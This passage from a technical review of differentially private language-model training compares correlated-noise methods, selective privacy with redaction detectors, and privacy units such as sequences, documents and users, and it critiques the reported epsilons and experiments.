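Cancelling half the noise raises the noise variance of each gradient after the first from 1 under DP-SGD to 1.66, but the sum of the gradients is more accurate. Cancelling all of it is no better than DP-SGD, because a gradient from step 1 then appears at full strength in all four results.

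The advantage of linking the noise grows with the number of training steps. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* that cancelling a fraction $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ of the previous draw over $n$ steps makes the variance grow like $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. For 10,000 steps, the variance of the final sum is about 100 instead of 10,000, so the standard deviation of the noise is ten times smaller. More elaborate patterns reduce the variance further. Removing a record changes the model, and therefore every later gradient, but they prove that with Gaussian noise the privacy calculation can treat the sequence of models as fixed.

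### When a record returns

Most training runs pass over the data several times, and the traces of a record's different appearances can overlap. Suppose a record joins steps 1 and 3 with the same gradient. Its traces in the four results are then 1, ½, 1¼ and ⅝, with a squared length of 3.20. Calculating the two appearances separately and adding their squared lengths would give 2.58, which is too low. The sensitivity must therefore cover all the steps in which a record appears. (Copies of the same secret in different records are a separate problem.)

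| Steps the record joins | Variance of final sum, independent noise | Variance of final sum, half cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 5.61 |
| All four | 16 | 17.20 |

Independent noise works better than correlated noise if a record may be used in every step. Pillutla and colleagues prove this for any number of steps and any pattern of noise cancellation, when the goal is to minimize the largest error in the running sum. Correlated noise can therefore help only if training limits how often, or how soon, a record is reused.

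### DP-FTRL and phone keyboards

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues brought correlated noise into private training with DP-FTRL in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021). FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader", an optimizer that calculates the model directly from the sum of all gradients so far. DP-FTRL estimates that sum with the tree of counts from the matrix mechanism example, using blocks of training steps in place of groups of people. Over 1,024 steps, each block needs noise with variance 11. Each running sum uses at most ten blocks, so its noise has variance at most 110, compared with up to 1,024 for independent noise.

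DP-FTRL doesn't need random batches, which makes it suitable for federated learning, where phones train on their own data and send only updates to a server. A phone typically takes part only when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server can't draw a uniformly random sample of users, but it can make each phone wait a minimum number of steps before joining again.

Google used DP-FTRL for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that in February 2022 Google deployed a Spanish next-word prediction model trained this way, its first production model with a formal privacy guarantee. The guarantee protected each user with $\rho = 0.81$ under zero-concentrated differential privacy. By the standard conversion, that is an epsilon of at most about 9.5 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. A year later, DP-FTRL models served ten language varieties, and Google required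 differential privacy for every new Gboard language model trained on phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) lists as an advantage of DP-FTRL that it doesn't require uniform sampling. These models are far smaller than today's chatbots, but they show that correlated noise works at scale.

### Random batches compete with cancellation

A trainer with all the data in one place can choose batches at random, and the resulting privacy amplification may help more than cancelling noise. Amplification is strongest when the guarantee is already strict. If each record has a 0.1% chance of joining a batch, a step's epsilon of 1 falls to 0.0017, but an epsilon of 10 falls only to 3.1.

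Combining the two is hard because the standard proof adds up independent steps, and correlated noise makes the steps dependent. DP-BandMF (banded matrix factorization), which Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this by limiting how long each trace lasts. It builds on 2022 work by Denisov and colleagues, who replaced the tree with a general matrix $R$ that has a row and a column for every step. The noise is $R^{-1}z$, where $z$ holds the independent draws. DP-BandMF allows only the first $b$ diagonals of $R$ (the bands) to be nonzero, so a gradient leaves traces in only $b$ results. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) notes that one band gives exactly DP-SGD.

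The trainer splits the data into $b$ parts and draws each batch at random from the next part in turn, so a record can return only after $b$ steps, when its earlier traces have ended. In the four-step example, two bands with entries of 1 and ½ give a final variance of 5.51 for a record in steps 1 and 3, slightly better than the 5.61 in the table.

The drawback is weaker privacy amplification. Pillutla and colleagues show that, once the trainer has scaled the noise to the length of the traces, the privacy guarantee equals that of DP-SGD with $b$ times the sampling rate and $1/b$ as many steps. Under the formula from the first section, in which the noise grows with $q\sqrt T$, this requires $\sqrt b$ times as much noise. Cancellation across $b$ bands can reduce the standard deviation of the final sum by a factor of at most $\sqrt b$, so where the formula holds, the cancellation can at best offset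 the extra noise.

The formula holds when the budget is strict. With a loose budget, the required noise barely depends on the sampling rate, so the trainer can use more bands without adding much noise. Image experiments fit this pattern. Pillutla and colleagues reproduce a CIFAR-10 comparison in which correlated noise without amplification beat independent noise with amplification once epsilon reached about 3. Correlated noise with amplification did best at every epsilon tested.

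A later replication found a smaller advantage. Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*, could reproduce the published DP-BandMF results only by tuning its settings on the test set, which inflates accuracy. With that tuning, DP-BandMF and DP-SGD scored the same at epsilons of 1 and 2, probably because the tuning had chosen a single band, and DP-BandMF led by about two points at epsilons of 5 and 8. When Gu and colleagues tuned on validation data instead, the lead shrank to 1.1 points at an epsilon of 5 and 0.5 points at 8.

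Better sampling may recover some of the lost amplification. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via $b$-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) analyses random batches in which a record's appearances are at least $b$ steps apart, and *Better Batches, Better Privacy* combines DP-BandMF with batches in which each record appears a fixed number of times, with random timing.

### NoiseCurve

DP-BandMF chooses how to cancel noise as if noise accumulated in the model, but later gradients partly correct it. When noise moves a parameter away from a good value, the next gradient pushes it back, more strongly where the loss curves more steeply. In a direction with curvature $\mu$ and learning rate $\eta$, each step removes a fraction $\eta\mu$ of the existing noise. After 20 steps, 12% of the noise remains when $\eta\mu$ is 0.1, and 98% remains when it is 0.001. Cancelling old noise is therefore most useful in flat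 directions, and subtracting noise that has already faded adds a new error.

Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, had already proved for linear regression that the advantage over DP-SGD depends on the curvature. Their bounds use the effective dimension, which is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one. Gu and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method, NoiseCurve. For an error function with constant curvature, they calculated exactly how much the noise raises the final error over $T$ steps:

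$$\frac{\eta^2 s^2}{2}\sum_i \mu_i\, v_i^{\top}(R^{\top}R)^{-1}v_i, \qquad v_{i,t} = (1-\eta\mu_i)^{T-t}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the independent draws, $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and $v_{i,t}$ is the share of the noise from step $t$ that remains at the end of training.

1. Assign random labels to public data and train the model on them.
2. Measure the curvature of the resulting model. For a large model, calculate only the largest values (about 1,000) and fit a curve that overestimates the rest.
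3. Find the banded matrix $R$ that minimizes the formula while keeping every trace at length 1.
4. Train on the private data with DP-BandMF, using this matrix.

Random labels force the model to be as uncertain as possible. In logistic regression, an example that the model assigns probability $p$ contributes curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half. The curvature of a completely uncertain model is therefore an upper limit on the curvature during real training. Gu and colleagues tested whether this also holds for neural networks trained on images. For a small network, the estimate was too low early in training, by a factor of at most 1.25. For a larger network, it was never too low. The estimate uses no private data, so a poor one would reduce accuracy but not privacy.

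For the language test, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on MNLI and estimated the curvature from Wikipedia text. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score about 33, and training without privacy reached 83.7.

| Epsilon | DP-SGD | DP-BandMF | NoiseCurve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.2 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 54.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| 8 | 63.8 | 69.6 | 73.4 |

NoiseCurve recovered 48% of the accuracy lost to privacy at an epsilon of 8 and 21% at an epsilon of 2. Most of the improvement (59% to 73%) came from DP-BandMF's ordinary correlated noise, and the rest came from curvature. Every NoiseCurve run beat every run of the other methods, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

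The true epsilons may be somewhat higher than stated. The published algorithm draws batches of a fixed size, but its accountant appears to assume Poisson subsampling. The epsilons also don't seem to include the privacy loss from tuning on private validation data. These problems affect all three methods, so they matter less for the ranking. Measuring curvature also takes a lot of computation, which Gu and colleagues say currently rules out models with billions of parameters.

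### Against a tuned baseline

Well-tuned DP-SGD does much better on MNLI than any method in that table. Yu, Naik and colleagues (*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, 2021) and Li, Tramèr and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, 2021) both fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with independent noise.

| Experiment | Parameters trained | Training examples | Epsilon | MNLI accuracy |
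|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, DP-SGD | LoRA | about 39,000 | 8 | 63.8 |
| Gu and colleagues, NoiseCurve | LoRA | about 39,000 | 8 | 73.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | LoRA | about 393,000 | 6.7 | 83.5 |
| Li, Tramèr and colleagues | All | about 393,000 | 8 | 83.3 |
| Li, Tramèr and colleagues | All | about 393,000 | 3 | 82.5 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to NoiseCurve because Gu and colleagues used only a tenth of the training data to save time. Using less data does little harm in non-private training, but in private training the noise needed per example is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

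The small dataset is only part of the explanation. Gu and colleagues trained for three passes in batches of 50, while Yu and colleagues trained for 20 passes in batches of 2,000. By a rough calculation, Gu and colleagues' runs had more than 20 times as much noise per example at an epsilon of 8. They also appear to have used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that the small batches and learning rates typical of ordinary fine-tuning work badly with noise.

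These choices can matter more than the noise scheme. Yu and colleagues trained all of RoBERTa-base's parameters with DP-SGD and reached only 53.1% on MNLI, 30 points below what Li, Tramèr and colleagues got with the same model. That gap is three times NoiseCurve's gain at an epsilon of 8. Yu and colleagues later attributed their low score to poor settings and low numerical precision.

Correlated noise probably does help in the small-batch setting that Gu and colleagues tested, since all three methods had the same data and tuning procedure. Their results don't show how much of the benefit would remain with the full dataset and large batches. Yu and colleagues' LoRA model scored 87.5% without privacy, four points above the private version, so a better noise scheme could gain at most about that much. Larger batches also bring each record back sooner, which leaves less room for the noise to cancel.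 The case for correlated noise is therefore strongest when training can't use large random batches, either because computation is scarce or because the trainer doesn't control who takes part, as with phones.

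## Can protection be limited to sensitive text?

A trainer can limit protection to sensitive text, but the guarantee then depends on the detector that finds that text. The usual methods train without noise on any secret the detector misses, and if it missed none, the trainer could delete every secret and would need no noise to protect them. The gain in model quality depends on how much text the detector marks. In tests on GPT-2, protecting only the marked tokens reversed 79% of the increase in perplexity caused by DP-SGD when the detector marked a ninth of the text, and none of it when the detector marked nearly half.

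### Neighbours that differ only in their secrets

*Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui et al., 2021) keeps the inequality that defines differential privacy but changes which datasets count as neighbours. A policy function marks each token of a record as sensitive or not, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the sensitive tokens of one record. For example, two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in whether one record says "My ID is 123" or "My ID is 456". They are not neighbours if the record says "Hello there" in one and "Hi there" in the other, because neither greeting contains anything sensitive. The definition therefore doesn't limit what the model can learn about that difference.

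The published definition is looser than these examples because it doesn't require the non-sensitive tokens to match, and a remark in the proof allows them to differ arbitrarily. Under that reading, ordinary training on the non-sensitive text would break the guarantee, so the examples must show the intended meaning.

Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, worked out what a guarantee of this kind means for an attacker who wants the secret. Suppose the attacker's best guess, made from the public part of the record alone, succeeds with probability $p$. Access to the model raises that to at most

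$$e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta.$$

For a random six-digit number and an epsilon of 2.58, the limit is about 13 in a million, plus $\delta$. Ordinary differential privacy with the same epsilon gives the same limit, so the two kinds of epsilon are comparable for this attack.

The guarantees of selective and standard differential privacy aren't comparable for membership inference, because selective privacy doesn't hide that a record was in the data. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a photo of the Batmobile, which identifies the owner even with the licence plate blurred.

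### Other privacy policies

The idea of writing a policy into the definition comes from databases. *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2013) represents a policy as a graph whose points are the possible values of a record. An edge joins two values that an attacker must not be able to tell apart. A location policy might join all the addresses within each district, so that an attacker could learn someone's district but not their address. A policy can also join values that differ in a single attribute. Changing both a person's name and phone number then takes two edges, so the guarantee for the two together weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$.

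*Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026), which applies Blowfish to synthetic tables, points out that a policy reduces the noise only if it lowers the sensitivity. In DP-SGD, a record with one secret word can still contribute a gradient of length $C$, so marking that word as secret doesn't reduce the noise unless the trainer also changes how the record enters training.

One-sided differential privacy marks whole records as sensitive or non-sensitive. Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues designed it in *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) to stop the exclusion attack. Suppose a building's tracking system reports everyone's location except when they are in the smokers' lounge. If the system returns nothing for Bob, he is in the lounge. Their definition therefore replaces a sensitive record with any other record, including a non-sensitive one, which hides whether the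 original was sensitive. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) explains one algorithm that satisfies the definition, which publishes each non-sensitive record with probability $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$. At an epsilon of 1, it withholds 37% of the non-sensitive records, so a missing record is no longer proof that the record was sensitive.

Selective differential privacy has no such defence, because both neighbours contain sensitive tokens. If a clinic's policy marks HIV diagnoses but not flu, the mark reveals the diagnosis, so the policy has to mark every diagnosis.

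Mahloujifar and colleagues introduced feature differential privacy, which generalizes the selective version to any kind of data. The trainer chooses a function that extracts the public part of a record, and two records are interchangeable if their public parts are equal. For text, the public part would be the record with its secrets masked. The researchers also define an add-or-remove version, which compares the trained model with the output of a hypothetical simulator that receives every other record but only the public part of the one added or removed.

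Mahloujifar and colleagues use the public part to lower the sensitivity. They split the model's error into a public loss, calculated from the public part alone, and a private loss, which is the full error minus the public loss. Only the private loss needs clipping and noise. If the public loss predicts the full error well, the remaining gradients are small and can be clipped tightly. On a table of shopping records, this method reached 46.8% accuracy at an epsilon of 8, compared with 24.6% for training on the public features first and then running DP-SGD on everything. On image generation, the two approaches performed about equally well. They didn't test language models.

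### Selective training and random batches

The first training method for selective differential privacy, Selective-DPSGD, works on recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a summary of it (the hidden state) from token to token. The method splits each batch into sensitive and non-sensitive stretches. It trains normally on the non-sensitive ones, then clips and adds noise to the gradients of the sensitive ones. It also adds noise to the hidden state after a sensitive stretch, because sensitive information would otherwise pass into the next normal update.

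On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, Shi, Cui and colleagues treated only digits, 2.8% of the tokens, as sensitive. Perplexity was 61 without privacy, 306 with DP-SGD and 160 with the selective method, at a stated epsilon of about 4.9 for both private models. On simulated customer service chats, where 18.3% of the tokens were sensitive, perplexity was 10.4 with the selective method and 11.8 with DP-SGD.

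Those selective epsilons are almost certainly too low. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that random batches don't in general amplify feature-level privacy, because updates from the public text can reveal which records are in the batch. Selective-DPSGD has this problem because it takes its noise-free and noisy updates from the same batch. Without amplification, using a record in a single noisy update has an epsilon of about 9 at the noise multiplier of 0.5 that Selective-DPSGD used on WikiText-2. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid the leak by drawing separate batches for the public and private losses.

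### Just Fine-tune Twice

Selective-DPSGD doesn't carry over easily to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because it relies on separating the private variables from the public ones. In *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022), Shi, Shea and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the whole record as private in a second stage. Their method, JFT, has two steps:

1. Mask every token that the detector marks, and fine-tune the model on the redacted text with ordinary training.
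2. Fine-tune the result on the original text with DP-SGD.

If the detector found every secret, the first stage used none of them and has a selective epsilon of 0. The second stage satisfies ordinary differential privacy, which implies selective differential privacy, so the total selective epsilon is that of the second stage. The two stages also use separate batches, so the amplification problem doesn't arise.

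Still, the stated epsilon may be too low for the definition the paper uses. DP-SGD accountants normally assume that neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record, but selective neighbours swap one secret for another. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that converting from the first definition to the second can double epsilon. Doubling would raise JFT's epsilon on WikiText-2 from 2.58 to 5.16, and the allowed probability ratio from 13 to 174. The limit on guessing a secret wouldn't change, because it follows from the add-or-remove definition.

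The detectors use spaCy, a standard language-processing library. The narrowest marks people, organizations, dates and places, and the next marks all 18 types of named entity that spaCy recognizes. The third adds proper nouns, pronouns, subjects and objects, and the broadest adds verbs. The table gives the perplexity of GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and on ABCD, a set of customer service conversations. The private models have epsilons between 1.96 and 2.71.

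| Detector | WikiText-2: tokens marked | Redacted only | JFT | ABCD: tokens marked | Redacted only | JFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four entity types | 11.3% | 22.50 | 21.86 | 2.7% | 6.98 | 6.09 |
| All entities | 16.4% | 24.32 | 22.55 | 3.1% | 7.32 | 6.25 |
| Plus pronouns, subjects, objects | 34.8% | 37.90 | 25.62 | 22.3% | 28.28 | 8.80 |
| Plus verbs | 45.0% | 54.29 | 27.19 | 28.6% | 65.45 | 12.93 |

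DP-SGD alone reached a perplexity of 27.05 on WikiText-2 and 8.31 on ABCD, against 20.48 and 4.96 without privacy. JFT is clearly better than DP-SGD when few tokens are sensitive. With the two heavier detectors it does worse than DP-SGD on ABCD, partly because it adds special tokens to GPT-2's vocabulary. DP-SGD with the same extra tokens had a perplexity of 17.75 on ABCD.

JFT's second step helps text generation because the model has to produce names and dates, which it can't learn from masks. The step can hurt classification, however. On MNLI with the lightest detector, accuracy was 86.7% for the redacted model and 85.7% for JFT, compared with 82.1% for DP-SGD.

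Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, conclude that redaction alone gives a selective epsilon of 0 if the detector is perfect. JFT weakens this guarantee to learn from the sensitive tokens, for example what a phone number looks like, so it's worth doing only if the model needs that knowledge.

### ATDP

JFT's second step still takes as much computation as DP-SGD. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing this step with a few passes of heavily noised training that concentrate on sensitive tokens. The method, ATDP, uses the same four detectors.

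1. Give each sensitive token, and each very common function word, a weight of 1. Give every other token a smaller weight $w$.
2. For each record, multiply each token's gradient by its weight and add the results.
3. Clip the record's total, sum over the batch and add noise, as in DP-SGD.
4. After each pass over the data, multiply the noise multiplier by a growth factor and a small random jitter. When it exceeds a ceiling, reset it to its starting value.

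The weight comes from the fraction $\alpha$ of tokens that are sensitive and a target share $r$ of the gradient that should come from them:

$$w = \frac{\alpha(1-r)}{r(1-\alpha)}.$$

Yu, Singh and colleagues set $r$ to one half and get $w \approx 0.2$ for typical text, which corresponds to one sensitive token in six. They define the sensitive share by squared gradient length, where the weight enters as $w^2$, but solve for $w$ as if it entered unsquared. If squared length is proportional to the number of tokens, a weight of 0.2 gives the sensitive tokens 83% of the total instead of the intended half.

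ATDP adds uniform noise and changes only the loss, although the paper describes the noise as targeted at sensitive tokens. The reweighting also works against forgetting, because a larger share of the clipped gradient comes from the secrets, and following that gradient trains the model to predict them. Any drop in memorization must therefore come from the noise. The published comparisons don't include the same noise schedule with equal weights, so it's unclear whether the weights help.

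### What the ATDP results show

The table gives the results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The canary was a six-digit number, so the maximum exposure is 19.9.

| Training | WikiText-2 perplexity | WikiText-2 exposure | ABCD perplexity | ABCD exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 20.48 | 8.03 | 3.36 | 11.87 |
| Redacted only | 24.67 | 5.60 | 4.47 | 6.65 |
| Redacted, then ATDP | 22.60 | 2.21 | 5.20 | 2.07 |
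| JFT | 23.45 | 2.80 | 3.78 | 4.70 |
| JFT, then ATDP | 23.87 | 0.43 | 4.57 | 1.93 |
| DP-SGD | 27.05 | 1.36 | 8.31 | 0.99 |

Redaction followed by ATDP had lower perplexity than JFT on WikiText-2 but not on ABCD. With a larger GPT-2, the combination had higher perplexity than JFT on both datasets. The reduction in computation is much clearer. Redaction and ATDP together used 2.6 units of GPU time on WikiText-2, compared with 40.6 for JFT, and 1.3 units on ABCD, compared with about 10.

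The reported epsilon covers only the last stage of the procedure. For redaction followed by ATDP on WikiText-2, Yu, Singh and colleagues report an epsilon below 2.58 and call the guarantee record-level differential privacy. But the redacted stage trains without noise on each record's remaining text and, as they acknowledge, has no such guarantee. With a perfect detector, JFT's proof would still give a selective guarantee, which protects the marked tokens but not the record. Although the paper calls ATDP post-processing, ATDP trains on the private records again, so it is not post-processing in the differential privacy sense.

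The proof also assumes that the token weights are fixed before training, but annotators check a 1% sample of sentences before each new pass and update the lists of words to mark or leave unmarked. An annotator who sees a surname in one record can therefore change that surname's weight in every other record, which breaks the rule that a record's weights may depend only on its own text. Yu, Singh and colleagues also send the sampled sentences to GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, and epsilon does not account for this disclosure of private text.

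The exposure scores are weak evidence too. A model that had never seen the canary would score at least 2.21 about 22% of the time and at least 2.80 about 14% of the time, because the canary's rank would be random. With one canary, the WikiText-2 scores can't distinguish ATDP, JFT and DP-SGD. JFT's score of 4.70 on ABCD would occur by chance only 4% of the time, so some memorization probably remained there.

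The paper says in one place that the canary appears once in the training data and in another that it appears ten times. Ten is more likely, because Shi, Shea and colleagues inserted the same phrase once and found an exposure below 3 even without differential privacy, far less than the 8.03 and 11.87 in the table. If there were ten copies in separate records, the epsilon for the secret would be ten times the stated one.

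It is also unclear which detector Yu, Singh and colleagues used. They say it was the heaviest one, but their redacted model had a perplexity of 24.67 on WikiText-2, while JFT's had 54.29 with that detector. JFT reported 24.32 with the detector that marks only named entities, so Yu, Singh and colleagues probably used something similar. The choice affects the weights. With the heaviest detector, which marks 45% of tokens, the formula gives $w = 0.82$, and ATDP would be almost the same as ordinary DP-SGD.

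### Secrets that no detector marks

The most serious gap in the tests is that Yu, Singh and colleagues measured the redacted model with a canary that the detector had missed, but assumed correct labels for ATDP. The fall in exposure from 5.60 to 2.21 therefore compares a case where the detector failed with one where it was assumed to work. If the detector had also caught the canary during redaction, the model would never have seen it, and its exposure would have been near chance before ATDP began.

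An unmarked secret passes through the redacted stage, so the model learns it without noise. Then ATDP gives it a small weight and JFT trains on it again. When Shi, Shea and colleagues deliberately labelled their canary as public, its exposure rose for both the redacted model and JFT. JFT's proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires a detector that finds every secret.

Real detectors miss some sensitive tokens. Shi, Shea and colleagues sampled small parts of their data and estimated that the detector for named entities found 96% to 98% of the sensitive tokens in WikiText-2. On ABCD, the estimate ranged from 63% to 97%. A detector that finds 97% would miss 30,000 secrets in a corpus that contains a million.

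Checking text by hand is the safest remedy, but it limits the amount of data. When Shi, Shea and colleagues fully checked ten Wikipedia articles and used only those in the first stage, JFT reached a perplexity of 26.72, barely better than DP-SGD's 27.05.

Shi, Shea and colleagues also tried adding light noise in the first stage, with better results. To choose the amount, they multiplied the probability of sampling a record by the detector's estimated miss rate, as if missing a secret were another random draw. This gave a perplexity of 25.21 at an estimated epsilon of 2.7 to 2.9, and the exposure of the missed canary stayed low. But a detector's mistakes aren't independent random draws. If it misses a name once, it will probably miss it every time, and the record containing that name is sampled as often as any other. They call the epsilon an empirical estimate, and it shouldn't be treated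 as a guarantee.

Confidentially redacted training, a method from Zhao and colleagues, handles missed secrets more rigorously. It removes repeated sentences so that extra copies of a secret don't weaken its guarantee, masks whatever an ordinary detector finds, and then applies a second detector that marks anything remotely suspicious. Sentences that contain a mask or a marked token go to DP-SGD, and the rest go to ordinary training. A secret that the first detector misses still gets the full DP-SGD guarantee if the second one catches it.

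Zhao and colleagues can also turn a miss rate into a proper bound, but only on average over secrets. If the detector misses a fraction $\gamma$ of secrets drawn from some distribution, the average guarantee is

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\big(1 + \gamma(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 2.58$ and a miss rate of 5%, $\varepsilon'$ is about 0.48. This bound assumes the attacker doesn't know which secrets the detector missed. For a secret it did miss, $\varepsilon$ is still 2.58. The second detector's own miss rate adds to $\delta$, so if it misses 1% of secrets, $\delta$ is at least 0.01, about ten thousand times the $10^{-6}$ that JFT used for text generation.

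The greater difficulty is deciding what counts as a secret. Shi, Shea and colleagues give the example "What are you going to do about the custody of the kids?", which reveals a divorce without naming anyone. Their two entity detectors leave it unchanged. The detector that removes the most text takes out nearly all the meaning, and using it causes the loss of quality shown in the JFT table.

Even a correctly marked secret can be obvious from the words around it. If only the word "cancer" is masked in a record about Anna's chemotherapy moving to Tuesday, an attacker can guess the word with near certainty. The probability $p$ in the guessing limit is then close to 1, so the limit $e^{\varepsilon}p$ is too high to be useful at any epsilon.

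## What does a per-sequence guarantee leave out?

A per-sequence guarantee leaves out anything spread over several sequences, such as a long document, a page that many websites copy, or most of what one person writes. DP-SGD protects every token in a sequence alike, so it needs no detector for sensitive text, but its guarantee covers only one sequence at a time. Google found no memorized text when it tested VaultGemma on about a million random samples of its training data. An outside test later found that the model could complete 7.6% of a set of passages that recur in public text. Both results are consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee.

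### How documents become sequences

Google's technical report on *VaultGemma* describes three steps between a document and the privacy guarantee.

1. Sample documents from many source datasets, giving better sources more weight. The same document can enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it enters fewer than three times.
2. Pack the documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Several short documents can share a sequence, and a long document can run across many.
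3. Train with DP-SGD, treating each sequence as one record. The guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of $1.1\times10^{-10}$ per sequence. If sampling produces two identical sequences, they count as two separate units.

A short email that fits inside one sequence gets the full guarantee if no copy appears elsewhere. An email that crosses a sequence boundary occupies two sequences. A 10,000-token document fills about ten sequences, or about 70 if Google sampled it seven times.

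Searching for identical sequences wouldn't find all of these copies, because each copy of a document may start at a different point in a sequence and so be cut in different places.

Packing also makes it awkward to state a guarantee for a whole document. If the trainer packs documents in order, deleting one shifts all the later text and changes many sequences that contained none of the deleted document. A document-level guarantee would need a different comparison, such as replacing the document with blank tokens of the same length.

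### Group privacy

A secret that appears in $k$ sequences gets $k$ times the epsilon, a rule known as group privacy. The delta follows from removing the sequences one at a time. Let $p_0$ be the probability of some set of outcomes when all $k$ are in the data, $p_1$ the probability after removing one of them, and so on down to $p_k$. Applying the definition of differential privacy once for each removal gives

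$$p_0 \le e^{\varepsilon}p_1 + \delta \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}p_k + \left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)\delta .$$

The bracket has $k$ terms, and the last is the largest. The $k$ sequences together therefore have a guarantee of

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta .$$

For VaultGemma, the formula gives these values.

| Sequences containing the secret | Epsilon | Delta |
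|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ |
| 2 | 4 | $1.6\times10^{-9}$ |
| 5 | 10 | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| 7 | 14 | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 24 | above 1 (no guarantee) |

At seven copies, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of about 1.2 million, compared with 7.4 for a single sequence.

This bound is loose. Adding up the terms in the bracket exactly, instead of rounding each one up to the largest, cuts the delta for seven copies to about $2\times10^{-5}$. The bigger problem is that the formula covers any private algorithm, so it ignores how DP-SGD works. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates the leak from DP-SGD directly. Copies of a secret leak only in the batches they join, so the paper treats the number of copies in each batch as random and adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. In an example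 with 2,000 steps and a 1% sampling rate, epsilon grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, even at values around 50. Under the general formula, epsilon grew exponentially when delta stayed fixed.

The difference is large for VaultGemma. Each sequence has about a 0.004% chance of joining a given batch, so seven copies behave almost like one sequence sampled seven times as often, because the chance that any two of them ever share a batch is only about 0.35%. A rough calculation with Ganesh's method gives an epsilon of about 6 for the seven copies, at the original delta of $1.1\times10^{-10}$. An epsilon of 6 still allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 400.

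### Sequences, documents and users

A trainer can avoid this arithmetic by choosing a larger privacy unit from the start.

| Privacy unit | What the guarantee hides | What can still add up |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One stretch of text | Long documents, copies, everything a person wrote |
| Document | One whole document | The author's other documents, copies and quotations elsewhere |
| User, as author | Everything one person wrote | What other people wrote about them |
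| User, as author or recipient | Everything one person sent or received | Messages between other people that mention them |

The right unit of privacy depends on how the data relates to people. Ramesh and colleagues protected whole documents when they fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia, to imitate settings in which each document belongs to a different person. The unit makes no difference if each person supplies exactly one sequence. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) describes such a case, where each user's records become one sequence per pass over the data. Web text has no such mapping between people and sequences, so Google considered the sequence a natural unit for VaultGemma. Its announcement of the model recommends user-level privacy where data clearly belongs to particular users.

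Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that most research protects individual examples. This protects people unequally, because they contribute very different numbers of examples. In the Enron emails studied by Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, the median sender wrote 2 of the 240,173 training emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. If every email has an epsilon of 1, the general formula gives the median sender an epsilon of 2 and the most prolific an epsilon of 5,049, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection.

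They compared two ways to give every sender the same guarantee.

- Group privacy keeps at most $k$ emails from each sender and trains with ordinary DP-SGD, with enough noise to hide $k$ emails at once.
- User-wise DP-SGD draws a batch of senders instead of emails. It averages the gradients of several emails from each sender, clips the average to length $C$, and adds noise as usual.

The table shows the perplexity of GPT-2 small after fine-tuning with LoRA. The second dataset, BookSum, contains book summaries, and the privacy unit is the book.

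| Epsilon per sender or book | Enron, group privacy | Enron, user-wise | BookSum, group privacy | BookSum, user-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| No noise, 10 records each | 19.53 | 18.64 | 25.62 | 24.12 |

User-wise DP-SGD was better in seven of the eight private comparisons, but by at most 0.2 points. On Enron, both methods were almost ten points behind noise-free training, even at an epsilon of 8.

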